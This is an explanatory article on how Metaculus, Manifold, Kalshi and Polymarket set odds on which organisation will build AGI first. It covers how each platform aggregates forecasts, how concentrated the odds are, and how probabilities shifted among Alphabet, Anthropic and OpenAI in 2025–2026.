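# Forecasting-platform odds on which organisation builds AGI first

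## What are these questions, and where do the percentages come from?

Forecasting platforms are websites that publish probabilities for future events, based on their users' forecasts or bets. Several host questions about which organisation will first build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive work. One is Metaculus' *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025), which opened on 7 August 2025 and closes at the end of 2075. On 7 June 2026, with 78 forecasters taking part, Metaculus showed 33.1% for Alphabet, the parent company of Google and the laboratory Google DeepMind. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had 26.4%, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had 21.6%. "Other" had 10.5%, and two further options shared the remaining 8.4%.

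Metaculus calculates its figure of 33.1% by applying a formula to forecasts from anyone with an account, and forecasters don't stake money. Other platforms produce their percentages quite differently, so a 30% on one site and a 30% on another are not the same kind of number.

AGI has no agreed test, so each question sets its own, and the choice can shift the forecast by years. In October 2026, the median Metaculus forecast was September 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI system and November 2030 for the first "general" one. The related term "transformative AI" is defined by effects rather than abilities, and means AI that changes the economy or society on a scale comparable to the industrial revolution. A laboratory could build AGI and keep it in-house without transforming anything, and a collection of narrower systems could transform the economy even if none of them were AGI.

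A question's resolution criteria are the written rules that decide which answer counts as correct. Metaculus likens them to a legal contract, and a careful forecaster predicts the outcome under those rules, even if the title suggests something different. For example, Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, has a market titled *Will China or the US announce ‘AGI’ first?* The title describes a race, but the market resolves YES if either country announces AGI by the end of 2030. Its 60% (undated, from three traders) is therefore the chance that either country makes an announcement by then, and gives no information about which.

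### Metaculus: a median that favours recent forecasts

Metaculus stresses in *Less Noise, More Truth* that it does not run a prediction market, and its users do not trade anything. On a multiple-choice question, each user enters a percentage for every option, and the percentages must add up to 100%. If they add up to 98.5%, the user can press a button to spread the missing 1.5 points proportionally across the options.

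The published figure is the Community Prediction. To compute it, Metaculus takes each person's latest forecast, numbers these from oldest to newest, and gives forecast number n a weight proportional to e^√n, so newer forecasts count more. The site then takes the weighted median, the value with half the total weight on either side. Using a median keeps a few extreme forecasts from moving the figure much, and the weights let the figure respond to news even when most users have not updated their forecasts.

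The AGI question had 98 forecasters by October 2026, but its percentage gives much more weight to recent forecasts. If all 98 forecasts still stand, the newest ten carry about 44% of the weight, and the oldest 49 together carry less than 4%. The number of forecasters therefore overstates how many people are determining the percentage at any moment.

To limit stale forecasts, Metaculus also withdraws a forecast by default once 10% of the question's life has passed since it was made, unless the user renews it. This does very little here, because 10% of a fifty-year question is five years, which lets a forecast from August 2025 stand until August 2030.

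Medians also cause a difficulty of their own on multiple-choice questions, because medians taken option by option rarely add up to 100. Take three invented forecasters and four options:

| | Alphabet | Anthropic | OpenAI | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (oldest forecast) | 50 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 100 |
| Ben | 30 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 100 |
| Chloe (newest forecast) | 20 | 25 | 45 | 10 | 100 |
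| Weighted median | 30 | 25 | 20 | 10 | 85 |
| Rescaled to 100 | 35.3 | 29.4 | 23.5 | 11.8 | 100 |

The e^√n rule gives Ana 22% of the weight, Ben 33% and Chloe 45%. None of them has a majority, so the weighted median is the middle value in each column. The last line assumes the medians are made to add up to 100% in the simplest way, by dividing each one by their total.

The resulting distribution matches none of the three forecasters' own. "Other" comes out at 11.8% although all three gave it 10%, and Chloe's high forecast for OpenAI barely affects the result. A gap of a point or two between candidates doesn't mean much on a question that combines forecasts this way.

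Metaculus awards cash prizes in its tournaments and hires professional forecasters for certain projects, but on an ordinary question, users get a score. Every score in Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* is based on the natural logarithm of the probability the user gave to the answer that turned out to be right. Because of the logarithm, users get the best score on average by entering the probability they believe. Someone who thinks a fair die has a 17% chance of showing a six can expect a worse score from entering 5% or 30% than from entering 17%.

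The Baseline score compares a forecaster with somebody who spreads the probability evenly. An even spread earns 0 and certainty in the right answer earns 100, which for N options and a probability p on the right answer gives

100 × (1 + ln p / ln N).

Anyone who copied the June 2026 figures onto the six-option AGI question would score +38 if Alphabet won and −26 if the winner fell under "Other".

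The Peer score is the average difference between a forecaster's log score and each of the other forecasters' log scores on the same question, times 100. If Alphabet won in the three-person example, Ana would get +71, Ben −5 and Chloe −66. The scores always sum to zero, so a forecaster gains only by doing better than the others on average.

These scores are for a single moment. Metaculus averages a user's score over the whole period a question was due to stay open, counting any time after an early resolution as zero. Without this rule, users could raise their scores by predicting "yes" early and "no" late. If the first AGI arrives in November 2030, the median date above, only about a tenth of this question's fifty-year period will have passed. A forecaster who had stood at +38 since opening day would then end up with about +4, and the −26 would shrink to about −3. Forecasters therefore have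 very few points at stake on this question, which could help explain any forecasts that look unconsidered or out of date.

### Manifold: play money and an automatic counterparty

Manifold is a prediction market that uses play money called mana, which the site gives to new users. Users buy shares in an answer, and each share pays one mana if that answer is correct and nothing otherwise.

Traders on Manifold can always bet against an automated market maker, a pool of shares governed by a formula, so they don't have to wait for someone to take the other side. In the simplest version, the pool holds YES and NO shares, the formula keeps the product of the two quantities constant, and the probability of YES equals the number of NO shares divided by the total number of shares in the pool.

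If the pool holds 140 YES and 60 NO shares, the probability is 30%. Suppose a trader then spends 20 tokens on YES. The market maker turns the tokens into 20 new shares of each kind, which brings the pool to 160 YES and 80 NO. It then gives the trader 55 YES shares, enough to return the product of the two share counts to its old value of 8,400. The pool now holds 105 YES and 80 NO, and the probability is 43%. With a pool ten times the size, the same 20 tokens would have raised it only to about 31%. Manifold uses a weighted version of this rule, but one modest bet can still move the percentage a long way in a thin market, whoever makes it and for whatever reason.

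*Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?* is the main Manifold question on the subject. Only one of its eight answers can win, so a full set of eight YES shares pays exactly one token, and the eight probabilities should sum to 100%. Manifold links the answers to maintain that total. If a buyer pushes OpenAI from 29% to 35%, the software sells shares in the other seven answers in the same transaction until their probabilities sum to 65%.

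Because the answers are linked, a bet against one raises the odds of all the others. One trader bet 50 tokens against OpenAI on the grounds that Anthropic was hiring OpenAI's people away. That bet slightly raised the odds of all seven other answers, including Meta, xAI and the world's governments as well as Anthropic.

Metaculus gives the most weight to whoever forecast most recently, while Manifold gives the most weight to whoever is willing to bet the most tokens.

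### Kalshi and Polymarket: cash and an order book

People bet real money on Kalshi and Polymarket, the two largest prediction markets. Each market keeps an order book, a running list of the prices at which traders offer to buy and sell. A trade happens when a buyer's price meets a seller's. The percentage displayed is usually the last traded price or the midpoint between the highest offer to buy and the lowest offer to sell.

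A contract pays one dollar if the event happens and nothing otherwise. Someone who buys at 30 cents risks 30 cents to gain 70, and breaks even over many such bets if 30% of them pay out, so people commonly read a 30-cent price as a 30% chance.

The price only approximates the probability when an event is years away. A buyer who could earn 4% a year elsewhere and must wait four years for the dollar needs a true chance of about 35% to justify paying 30 cents, unless the exchange pays interest on the money it holds. Fees raise the required chance further.

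The AGI contracts on these exchanges mostly concern announcements, and they pay out on a company's own statement whether or not it is true. In April 2026, Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a crypto-wallet company's listing of a Kalshi contract, showed a 15% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI before 2027 and a 44% chance that it would do so before 2030. In June 2026, the companion contract, in Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*, showed a 71% chance that any company would announce it before 2030. Neither contract covers which company will be first, and dividing one price by the other doesn't give those odds, because several companies could make the announcement before the deadline and each would count.

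### The questions now open

Metaculus added multiple-choice questions only around the end of 2023. Before that, the site could ask who would build AGI only through yes-or-no questions or groups of them, and the probabilities in a group did not have to add up to 100%. Two questions in the older format are still open. In October 2026, the Metaculus forecasts were 87% that the research group behind the first AGI would be part of a for-profit corporation and 11% that it would be part of a government project. The total of 98% looks sensible, but the software did not constrain it, and the two questions drew different numbers of forecasters.

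Some questions address the subject indirectly. Metaculus' *If the first AGI is developed by a publicly traded company* asks whether that company's shares will have performed at least 1.5 times as well as the world market over a period ending two months earlier. In effect, it asks whether investors will anticipate the winner. Another Manifold question asks whether AGI will come from a company that mainly sells access to a model over an API, a connection that lets other firms' software use an AI system for a fee.

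| Question | Platform | Answers | Opened | Closes | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who will develop the first AGI? | Metaculus | Six, including Alphabet, Anthropic, OpenAI and "Other" | 7 August 2025 | 31 December 2075 | 98 (October 2026) |
| *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?* | Manifold | Eight: five named companies or groups, another company, a government, a university or non-profit | By April 2025 | End of 2029 | 60 (undated) |
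| First AGI from a for-profit corporation? | Metaculus | Yes or no | — | — | 129 (October 2026) |
| First AGI from a government project? | Metaculus | Yes or no | — | — | 97 (October 2026) |
| First AGI from a listed company: shares ahead of the market? | Metaculus | Yes or no | — | — | 47 (undated) |
| AGI from a company that sells a model over an API? | Manifold | Yes or no | About August 2024 | 2040 | 88 (undated) |
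| China or the US to announce AGI? | Manifold | Yes or no | — | End of 2030 | 3 (undated) |

These percentages come from small groups of forecasters. On Metaculus, around 1,900 people have forecast when the first general AI system will arrive, nearly twenty times as many as have forecast who will build it.

The list is probably incomplete. In late 2025 Rocket Drew reported in The Information that Google DeepMind was the favourite to develop AGI first in two Manifold markets, which the article does not name. The eight-answer market, *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?*, does not match this report well. It had OpenAI ahead of Google by 31% to 20% in April 2025, with 51 traders, and still by 29% to 24% once it had 60 traders. Unless Google took the lead for a time around the date of the article, Drew was looking at two other markets, and Manifold's users were backing different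 favourites in different markets.

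## How concentrated are the forecasts?

Of the four platforms, only Metaculus and Manifold publish a full set of odds on who will be first. Their latest available figures are more than six months apart.

| | Metaculus | Manifold |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 7 June 2026 | 24 November 2025 |
| Participants | 78 forecasters | 60 traders |
| Alphabet, including Google DeepMind | 33.1% | 24% |
| Anthropic | 26.4% | 12% |
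| OpenAI (on Manifold, together with Microsoft) | 21.6% | 29% |
| xAI or another project led by Elon Musk | — | 10% |
| Meta | — | 6% |
| Another specific company | — | 10% |
| A government or coalition of governments | — | 9% |
| A university, non-profit or independent researcher | — | 0.7% |
| "Other" | 10.5% | — |
| Two options without a displayed name | 8.4% | — |
| Total | 100% | 100.7% |

The Metaculus column has two unnamed options because the figures come from a sidebar next to another Metaculus question, *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?* The sidebar names the four most likely answers and groups the rest as "2 others". Those two could well be companies that Manifold lists by name, such as xAI and Meta.

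The Metaculus odds may have changed considerably since June 2026. The question had 98 forecasters by October, 20 more than in June. Under the site's weighting rule, the newest 20 of 98 forecasts carry about 70% of the weight if all 98 are still active. The forecasts behind the June odds could therefore carry less than a third of the weight in the October odds.

Both platforms rank the same three laboratories highest, but in a different order. The gap in dates doesn't explain this, because Metaculus already had Alphabet ahead of OpenAI by 35.2% to 21.5% in November 2025. The wording might partly explain it, since Manifold's market, *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?*, resolves to the first organisation to reveal AGI publicly, so a laboratory that builds it in secret can lose. If no organisation has succeeded by 2030, the market resolves to the one that has made the most progress.

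The odds that a company will announce AGI are more recent, but they are a poor substitute for odds on who builds it first. In May 2026, a Manifold market with 11 traders gave xAI and OpenAI each a 14% chance of claiming AGI before 2027, and Google DeepMind 12%. In the first-builder market, OpenAI's probability was nearly three times xAI's. The announcement odds, like those in the Kalshi contracts, are not shares of one total, and a company's readiness to claim AGI differs from its progress towards building it.

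### Three measures of concentration

The simplest measure is the leader's share, the probability given to the most likely organisation. On Metaculus, Alphabet leads with 33.1%. On Manifold, OpenAI leads with 29%, but rounding makes the platform's percentages add up to 100.7%. Dividing each by 1.007 corrects this and gives OpenAI 28.8%.

The top three organisations have a combined share of 81.1% on Metaculus (33.1 + 26.4 + 21.6) and 65% on Manifold (29 + 24 + 12). The Manifold figure is 64.5% after rescaling.

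Neither measure uses the whole distribution. The top three on Metaculus would still add up to 81.1% if Alphabet had 59.1% and the other two had 11% each, and that would be a much more lopsided forecast. The effective number of contenders takes every option into account. It is one divided by the sum of the squared probabilities:

effective number = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

If N contenders are equally likely, each has probability 1/N, the squared probabilities add up to 1/N, and the effective number is N. If one contender is certain to win, the effective number is 1. Economists use the same sum of squares, called the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, to measure how far a few firms dominate an industry. The sum is also the chance that two winners drawn independently from the distribution would be the same organisation.

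For the June figures on Metaculus, the four visible options contribute:

| Option | Probability | Squared |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 0.331 | 0.1096 |
| Anthropic | 0.264 | 0.0697 |
| OpenAI | 0.216 | 0.0467 |
| "Other" | 0.105 | 0.0110 |
| Total | 0.916 | 0.2370 |

The effective number is between 4.10 and 4.16, depending on how the two hidden options split the remaining 0.084. An even split adds 2 × 0.042² = 0.0035 to the sum of squared probabilities, which gives 1 / 0.2405 = 4.16. If one option has nearly all of it, the two add up to 0.084² = 0.0071, which gives 1 / 0.2441 = 4.10. The range is narrow because squaring shrinks small probabilities, so the hidden options hold 8.4% of the probability but make up at most 3% of the sum.

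This calculation treats "Other" as a single contender, although it could cover dozens of organisations. If it covered a great many contenders with a tiny chance each, it would add almost nothing to the sum, and the effective number would rise to at most about 4.4. So the Metaculus forecast is about as spread out as a contest between four equally likely organisations, whatever the site's vague options cover.

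For Manifold, the eight squares add up to 0.1878. Dividing by 1.007² gives 0.1852, and the effective number is 5.4.

### Six options against eight

Manifold's effective number is higher than Metaculus's (5.4 against 4.2) partly because the two sites divided up the field differently, so the gap doesn't by itself show that Manifold's traders see a more open contest. The effective number can't exceed the number of options, which is six on Metaculus and eight on Manifold. Outside the top three laboratories, Metaculus has three options, while Manifold has five: Meta, xAI, other companies, governments and universities. Splitting one option into several raises the effective number even if nobody's opinion has changed.

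One way to compare the platforms is to reduce both to the same four options: Alphabet, Anthropic, OpenAI and everyone else. "Everyone else" then has 18.9% on Metaculus and 35.5% on Manifold. The effective number becomes 3.8 on Metaculus and 3.6 on Manifold. This reverses the order and makes Manifold look slightly more concentrated, because "everyone else" is now its largest option.

The opposite treatment is to suppose that everyone else consists of countless tiny contenders. That gives 4.4 for Metaculus and 6.5 for Manifold.

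| Measure | Metaculus, June 2026 | Manifold, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's share | 33.1% (Alphabet) | 28.8% (OpenAI) |
| Combined share of the top three | 81.1% | 64.5% |
| Effective number, options as listed | 4.1 to 4.2 | 5.4 |
| Effective number, everyone else as one contender | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Effective number, everyone else as countless tiny ones | 4.4 | 6.5 |

The Manifold figure depends heavily on how one treats organisations outside the top three, while the Metaculus figure barely does, because Metaculus forecasters give those organisations little probability. The combined share of the top three is the safer measure for comparing the platforms, because both sites list those three laboratories separately and the total doesn't depend on how each site divides the rest.

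Even there, the different dates explain a good part of the gap. The two columns of the table differ by nearly seventeen points, but in November 2025, the month of the Manifold figures, the three laboratories had 74.4% on Metaculus, about ten points from their Manifold total. It is a little surprising that Metaculus gives newcomers and other outsiders a lower probability than Manifold does, because its question allows them far more time to overtake today's leaders. The Metaculus question stays open until the end of 2075, while Manifold's market ends in 2029, or 2030 at the latest.

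A separate Manifold market offers a rough check on the lower figure. In April 2026, with 88 traders, it showed a 67% chance that AGI would come from a company whose main product involves selling access to a model over an API. The market's description names OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as examples, and excludes Apple and Musk's X and Tesla as of August 2024. The 67% is close to the 64.5% for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but other firms also sell access this way, so 67% is best read as an upper limit on what these traders would give the three together.

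### What a 33% favourite means

Neither platform gives any organisation a better-than-even chance of being first. Alphabet leads on Metaculus at odds of two to one against, and OpenAI leads on Manifold at about five to two against. Two organisations together pass 50% on each platform, with Alphabet and Anthropic at 59.5% on Metaculus and OpenAI and Google at 52.6% on Manifold. Calling either leader "the favourite to build AGI" is accurate only in the sense that it is more likely to be first than any other single organisation.

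Metaculus puts the odds at better than four to one that the first AGI comes from Alphabet, Anthropic or OpenAI. Which of them is ahead may matter little for a policy that would apply to all three alike, such as a safety test for advanced models. The forecast is not much help to an investor choosing one of them.

These probabilities also don't measure how close the race is. If forecasters give three laboratories a third each, the three might be level, or one might be two years ahead without outsiders knowing which. The odds would be the same in both cases because they depend on what forecasters know.

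A settled question on Good Judgment Open gives some sense of how such a distribution can turn out. The options for *What organization's AI model will perform best in the 2025 ARC Prize* were six named AI developers and "Another organization". The ARC Prize is a contest based on abstract puzzles meant to test general reasoning. The final forecast, from 23 people, had OpenAI first at 29%, followed by the eventual winner, "Another organization", at 28% and Google at 17%. The forecast's effective number was 4.8, between the figures for Metaculus and Manifold.

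One result can't show whether 28% was the right probability. The contest also limits entrants' computing power, which removes much of the large laboratories' advantage, and nobody will impose such a limit on the builders of AGI. Still, a leader with a 29% chance should lose about seven times in ten, and the catch-all option can be as likely to win as any named company.

The obvious candidates within "Other" are new laboratories founded to build AGI. The forecasting company FutureSearch looked at six of them in *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*: SSI, Thinking Machines, Reflection AI, Ineffable, Yann LeCun's AMI and Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop. FutureSearch forecasts that three won't reach the level of the leading laboratories until the mid to late 2030s. Metaculus forecasters give only about a one-in-four chance that the first general AI system will arrive after October 2036.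 To build AGI first, those three would therefore need it to come late and would still have to beat everyone else to it.

Metaculus users expect some newcomers among the leading laboratories. In June 2026, the Metaculus forecast on a question listed as "Number of New Leading AI Labs" was 49.8% for "0 or 1", from 41 forecasters, which leaves about an even chance of two or more. This is consistent with the 10.5% for "Other" if forecasters think that new laboratories will mostly catch up without building AGI first.

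The 81.1% is harder to reconcile with the 87% that Metaculus forecasters gave a for-profit corporation in October. If the three leading companies account for 81 points of that, only about six are left for every other company, including Meta, xAI and all of China's. Manifold's traders gave those other companies 26%. Nobody forecast the six points directly, since the two Metaculus figures come from different groups of people, four months apart. But such a small remainder suggests that 81.1% is somewhat high or that 87% is too low.

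### Disagreement and uncertainty can look the same

A forecast can be spread out because individual forecasters are unsure or because they are each confident of a different winner.

Suppose the three invented forecasters from before, Ana, Ben and Chloe, have only three laboratories to choose from. In the first case, Ana gives Alphabet 90% and the other two laboratories 5% each. Ben does the same for Anthropic, and Chloe for OpenAI. In the second case, each forecaster gives every laboratory a third. Averaging the forecasts gives each laboratory a third in both cases. The Metaculus method gives the same result. In the first case, the weighted median for every laboratory is 5%, and rescaling the three medians to total 100% makes each 33.3%. The combined forecast has an effective number of 3 in both cases, although each person's own forecast in the first case has an effective number of only 1.2.

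When the combined forecast is a simple average, its spread divides exactly into the two parts. Take 1 minus the sum of squares as the measure of spread, so that 0 means certainty. Then

spread of the average forecast = average spread of the individual forecasts + disagreement

where disagreement is the variance between forecasters on each option, added up over the options. In the first case this works out as 0.67 = 0.19 + 0.48, and in the second as 0.67 = 0.67 + 0. The published percentages are enough to calculate the left-hand side, which is about 0.76 for Metaculus in June. Splitting it into the two parts on the right takes the individual forecasts. The equation also holds only loosely for Metaculus, which uses medians.

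Medians can hide disagreement entirely. If three of five equally weighted forecasters give Alphabet 90% and the other two give OpenAI 90%, with 5% for each remaining laboratory, the average is 56% for Alphabet, 39% for OpenAI and 5% for Anthropic, an effective number of 2.1. The medians are 90%, 5% and 5%, an effective number of 1.2. The median forecast gives OpenAI the same chance as Anthropic, which nobody backs, even though two of the five forecasters are nearly sure of OpenAI. A Metaculus distribution can therefore look more concentrated than the opinions behind it, which could partly explain why the top three have a larger share there than on Manifold.

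A market price is ambiguous in the same way. OpenAI's 29% on Manifold might be a figure that most traders find reasonable, or the point at which believers and sceptics had staked all the tokens they were willing to risk.

Metaculus has sometimes displayed more than the median on its yes-or-no questions, and these figures show that the amount of disagreement can vary widely. When 32 people had forecast on *Five years after AGI, will a single AI company dominate the world economy?* (2024), the median was 7.0% and the mean was 14.1%. If each person counted equally, the lower half gave at most 7%, so the upper half must have averaged at least 21%. Once 58 people had forecast, the median was 3%, with a displayed range from 1% to 14%. The median alone doesn't show that a sizeable minority thought the chance was several times higher.

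The forecasts are much closer together on another Metaculus question, MaxR's *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI*, which is about whether a university will build the first AGI. Among 92 forecasters, the median was 4.0% and the mean 5.5%. By the same reasoning, the upper half could have averaged as little as 7%. Although both questions had a combined forecast in single figures, this one probably didn't conceal a real dispute as the earlier one did.

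The published 33.1% could reflect disagreement among forecasters or uncertainty they all share. If they disagree, some may have better information or a better argument, and a reader who can tell which ones do has good reason to depart from that figure. If they all share the same uncertainty, reading their arguments won't reduce it much, and the next useful evidence will have to come from the laboratories.

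## How has the probability moved between the labs?

On Metaculus, Anthropic's chance of building AGI first rose from 17.7% in November 2025 to 26.4% in June 2026, moving it past OpenAI into second place. Most of that gain came from organisations outside the top three. Alphabet led throughout, and OpenAI's chance barely changed. Manifold's figures cover an earlier period, April to November 2025, when Anthropic's chance fell.

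The earliest available Metaculus figures date from late October 2025, about eleven weeks after the question opened. They appear in a sidebar on the page for another Metaculus question, Anthony's *When (if ever) will a Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI be launched?* (2020). The figures for 8 November come from a similar sidebar on the page for isinlor's *Will one of the first AGI claim to be conscious?* (2020). Each date below is the day somebody saved a copy of the page, so the figures may be slightly older.

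| Date | Alphabet | OpenAI | Anthropic | Everyone else | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late October 2025 | 32.7% | 23.2% | 18.0% | 26.1% | 58 |
| 8 November 2025 | 34.6% | 21.2% | 18.2% | 26.0% | 61 |
| 20 November 2025 | 35.2% | 21.5% | 17.7% | 25.6% | 61 |
| 31 March 2026 | 33.3% | 21.5% | 20.5% | 24.7% | 72 |
| 7 June 2026 | 33.1% | 21.6% | 26.4% | 18.9% | 78 |

The first two rows show roughly how much the odds fluctuate. In about two weeks, with only three more forecasters, Alphabet gained 1.9 points and OpenAI lost 2.0. Alphabet's fall of 2.1 points between November and June is about the same size, so it may mean nothing. Anthropic's rise of 8.7 points is much too large to dismiss in the same way.

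### Where Anthropic's gain came from

The 31 March figures split the period into two quite different parts.

| Change in percentage points | 20 November to 31 March | 31 March to 7 June | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | +2.8 | +5.9 | +8.7 |
| Alphabet | −1.9 | −0.2 | −2.1 |
| OpenAI | 0.0 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Everyone else | −0.9 | −5.8 | −6.7 |

Anthropic's probability rose slightly over the winter, mostly as Alphabet's fell. In the spring it rose twice as much in half the time, and nearly all of that gain came from organisations outside the top three.

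The percentages have to total 100, so a rise for Anthropic must lower something else even if forecasters have no new opinion about the other candidates. If they had simply raised Anthropic to 26.4% and scaled everyone else down in proportion, Alphabet would have ended at 31.5%, OpenAI at 19.2% and the outsiders at 22.9%. The outsiders actually ended four points below that, while Alphabet and OpenAI each ended about two points above it. The outsiders' chances therefore fell by more than Anthropic's rise required. OpenAI's probability stayed flat, but its share of the probability not assigned to Anthropic rose from 26% to 29%.

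It isn't clear whether the 6.7 points that outsiders lost came from unnamed newcomers, established companies, or both, because in November the sidebar grouped "Other" with the two smallest named options.

### Could new forecasters alone explain the rise?

The number of forecasters grew from 61 to 78 between November and June. Perhaps the original 61 never changed their forecasts, and the 17 newcomers gave Anthropic a higher probability than the original group did.

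If Metaculus published a plain average, this would be hard to believe. The newcomers' average forecast for Anthropic would have to be

(78 × 26.4 − 61 × 17.7) / 17 = 57.6%,

more than twice the published figure. The spring rise looks even less likely on this basis. Only six people joined between 31 March and 7 June, and they would have needed to give Anthropic 97% on average.

But the Metaculus median gives more weight to recent forecasts. If the 17 newcomers made the 17 most recent forecasts, they held about 68% of the weight in June, and a group with more than half the weight can set the median by itself. If all 17 had given Anthropic 26%, the median would have been 26% whatever the other 61 forecast, ignoring the final rescaling to 100%. The newcomers therefore didn't need an unusually high opinion of Anthropic to produce that median.

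The six people who joined in the spring could not have set the median alone, because the newest six forecasts carry only about 32% of the weight, but they could have moved it a long way. If all six put Anthropic above 26%, the median would move from the midpoint of the 72 older forecasts to about three-quarters of the way up them. That would produce the June figure if a quarter of the older forecasts, by weight, were already at about 26% or higher, which is quite possible given the March median of 20.5%.

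Existing forecasters could have had the same effect as new ones, because a revised forecast is weighted as a recent one. At least some of them do revise, since all three laboratories' percentages changed between 8 and 20 November while the number of forecasters stayed at 61. In June the eleven newest forecasts carried just over half the weight, so eleven people, new or returning, could have produced all of Anthropic's rise.

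The test therefore can't separate new forecasters from earlier ones who changed their minds. The rise still suggests that people forecasting in the first half of 2026 rated Anthropic higher than people forecasting in 2025 did.

### Manifold from April to November 2025

Two dated copies exist of Manifold's main market, *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?*

| | 4 April 2025 | 24 November 2025 | Change in points |
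|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, with Microsoft | 31% | 29% | −2 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 24% | +4 |
| Anthropic | 16% | 12% | −4 |
| xAI or another Musk project | 12% | 10% | −2 |
| Another specific company | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| A government or coalition | 9% | 9% | 0 |
| Meta | 1.2% | 6% | +4.8 |
| University, non-profit or independent | 0.9% | 0.7% | −0.2 |
| Traders | 51 | 60 | |

Meta gained the most, rising from a negligible chance to half of Anthropic's. This may be because Meta was recruiting researchers from rival laboratories for a new superintelligence group in the summer of 2025, but no trader cited this as a reason. A few people could have moved the price, because total trading over these eight months was 1,134 tokens and Manifold was offering new users 1,000 tokens for joining.

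Anthropic's fall on Manifold is compatible with its rise on Metaculus because the two series overlap for only about a month, during which its Metaculus share was roughly flat. Its standing could have slipped during 2025 and recovered in 2026.

The platforms disagreed about the favourite in November 2025, with Alphabet ahead on Metaculus and OpenAI ahead on Manifold. OpenAI's lead over Google on Manifold had shrunk from 11 points in April to 5, and Google may have overtaken it soon afterwards. The Information reported that Google DeepMind led in two Manifold markets, and its report mentions heavy betting "last week" on the latest OpenAI model. That was probably GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released on 11 December 2025, according to Drew's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*. If so, the report dates from mid-December, three weeks after the last available copy of the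 main market.

A related Manifold market suggests that the disagreement lasted into 2026. On 1 May 2026, the 22 traders in *Which lab will be the first to reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?*, a market about a test of abstract reasoning, had OpenAI at 32%, Anthropic at 26%, Google at 23% and all others at 18%. Five weeks later, Metaculus had almost the same shares for Anthropic and all others. The platforms again differed on OpenAI and Google, with OpenAI about ten points higher on Manifold and Google about ten points lower. This is only weak evidence, because reaching 50% on one test is a much narrower achievement than AGI.

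### What people thought before 2025

No full set of first-builder odds is available from 2022 to 2024. The closest substitute is a copy of Manifold's *What will be true about the first AGI that becomes accessible to everyone?* saved on 30 November 2024. It gave a 34% chance that the developer would be a Chinese company, 32% that it would be an EU company, and 50% that the system would be OpenAI's GPT-6. These outcomes are mutually exclusive, but their probabilities total 116% because Manifold did not link the answers in this market. Several unrelated answers also stood at exactly 50%, so traders had probably paid them little attention.

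Comments from the time are more informative. In Manifold's *Who will lead the AGI race end of 2025?*, one trader wrote in November 2023 that OpenAI had been the clear leader until the previous week. OpenAI's board had just fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, Microsoft had offered him a job, and most of OpenAI's staff were threatening to follow him. The trader now considered Microsoft the obvious leader and thought Google and Meta were late and scrambling to catch up. Altman returned to OpenAI within days, and by April 2025 Microsoft's probability in that market was 6%. Two years after the comment, Metaculus forecasters rated Google's parent company well ahead of all the others.

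Opinions about the rest of the field now look just as wrong. One trader in Manifold's *What will be the top-3 AI labs in 2023?* counted Mistral and Perplexity among that year's top labs, but neither has its own answer in Manifold's market on who will build AGI first. Another trader wasn't sure that DeepMind had done anything all year. These are individual comments, not odds, but they suggest that views of who is ahead can change more in two years than the published percentages have in the months since October 2025.

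Forecasts of what kind of organisation will be first go back further and have hardly moved. In October 2024, the Metaculus forecasts shown alongside MaxR's question about universities were 89% for a for-profit corporation and 10% for a government project. Metaculus' *What type of research group will develop the first transformative AI?* (2023) showed 90% and 11% in July 2025. The October 2026 figures were 87% and 11%. The odds have therefore shifted mainly between companies, not from companies to other kinds of organisation.

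### What might have caused the moves

Forecasters have given very few reasons for the changes. The Metaculus question had three comments in November 2025 and five in June 2026, so at most a couple date from the period of Anthropic's rise. The only stated reason for a trade came from a Manifold trader who bet against OpenAI because staff were leaving for Anthropic. The trader had placed that bet by April 2025, before either of the dated changes began, and Anthropic's price then fell, so this reason explains none of the later movement. Other explanations rest only on events that happened at about the same time as the changes.

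Model releases fit the timing reasonably well. On 10 November 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led LMArena, a leaderboard that ranks chatbots by users' votes, according to Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first as of 13 November 2026* (2025). In about January 2026, traders on markets listed by Solflare gave Gemini a 51% chance of being the best AI at the end of the year and xAI's Grok 24%, which left at most 25% for Anthropic and everyone else. By June, a market listed by Struct, a site that tracks prediction markets, gave Anthropic an 85% chance of having the best model at the end of that month. Anthropic's standing in these short-term markets improved a great deal over the same months as its Metaculus forecast.

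Alphabet, however, lost only 0.2 points in the spring, although it should have lost the most if Metaculus forecasters were just following the current best model. They may instead have lost confidence in the outsiders. In January, traders gave xAI a 65% chance of having a top-ranked model at some point in 2026, compared with 54% for OpenAI. If xAI is one of the unnamed options on Metaculus, disappointment with Grok could explain part of the outsiders' fall, but no separate figure for xAI is available.

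Also in the spring period, the White House opposed expanding access to Mythos, a restricted Anthropic model, according to a Bloomberg report of 30 April 2026 cited by AI Prophecy Index, a site that checks predictions about AI. There is no evidence that any forecaster thought more highly of Anthropic because governments considered its model too sensitive to spread widely, though this might well have happened.

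Money is a somewhat better explanation, because at least one professional forecaster says he used it. In FutureSearch's analysis of new laboratories, the author writes that he tracked Anthropic's finances and predicted in January, before most of the movement on Metaculus, that the company would become the top laboratory of 2026. This shows that a careful observer could have foreseen the rise, but it is his own account of a successful prediction, and he doesn't connect it to the Metaculus question.

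Spending on computing might also help explain why Alphabet's probability held steady. AI Prophecy Index puts Alphabet's planned capital spending for 2026 at $180–190 billion, after an upward revision in late April. But a large budget alone doesn't lead forecasters to give a lab a high probability. The same list puts Meta at $125–145 billion, and Metaculus forecasters gave all organisations outside the top three, including Meta, a combined probability of less than 19%.

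### Did AGI come to seem closer?

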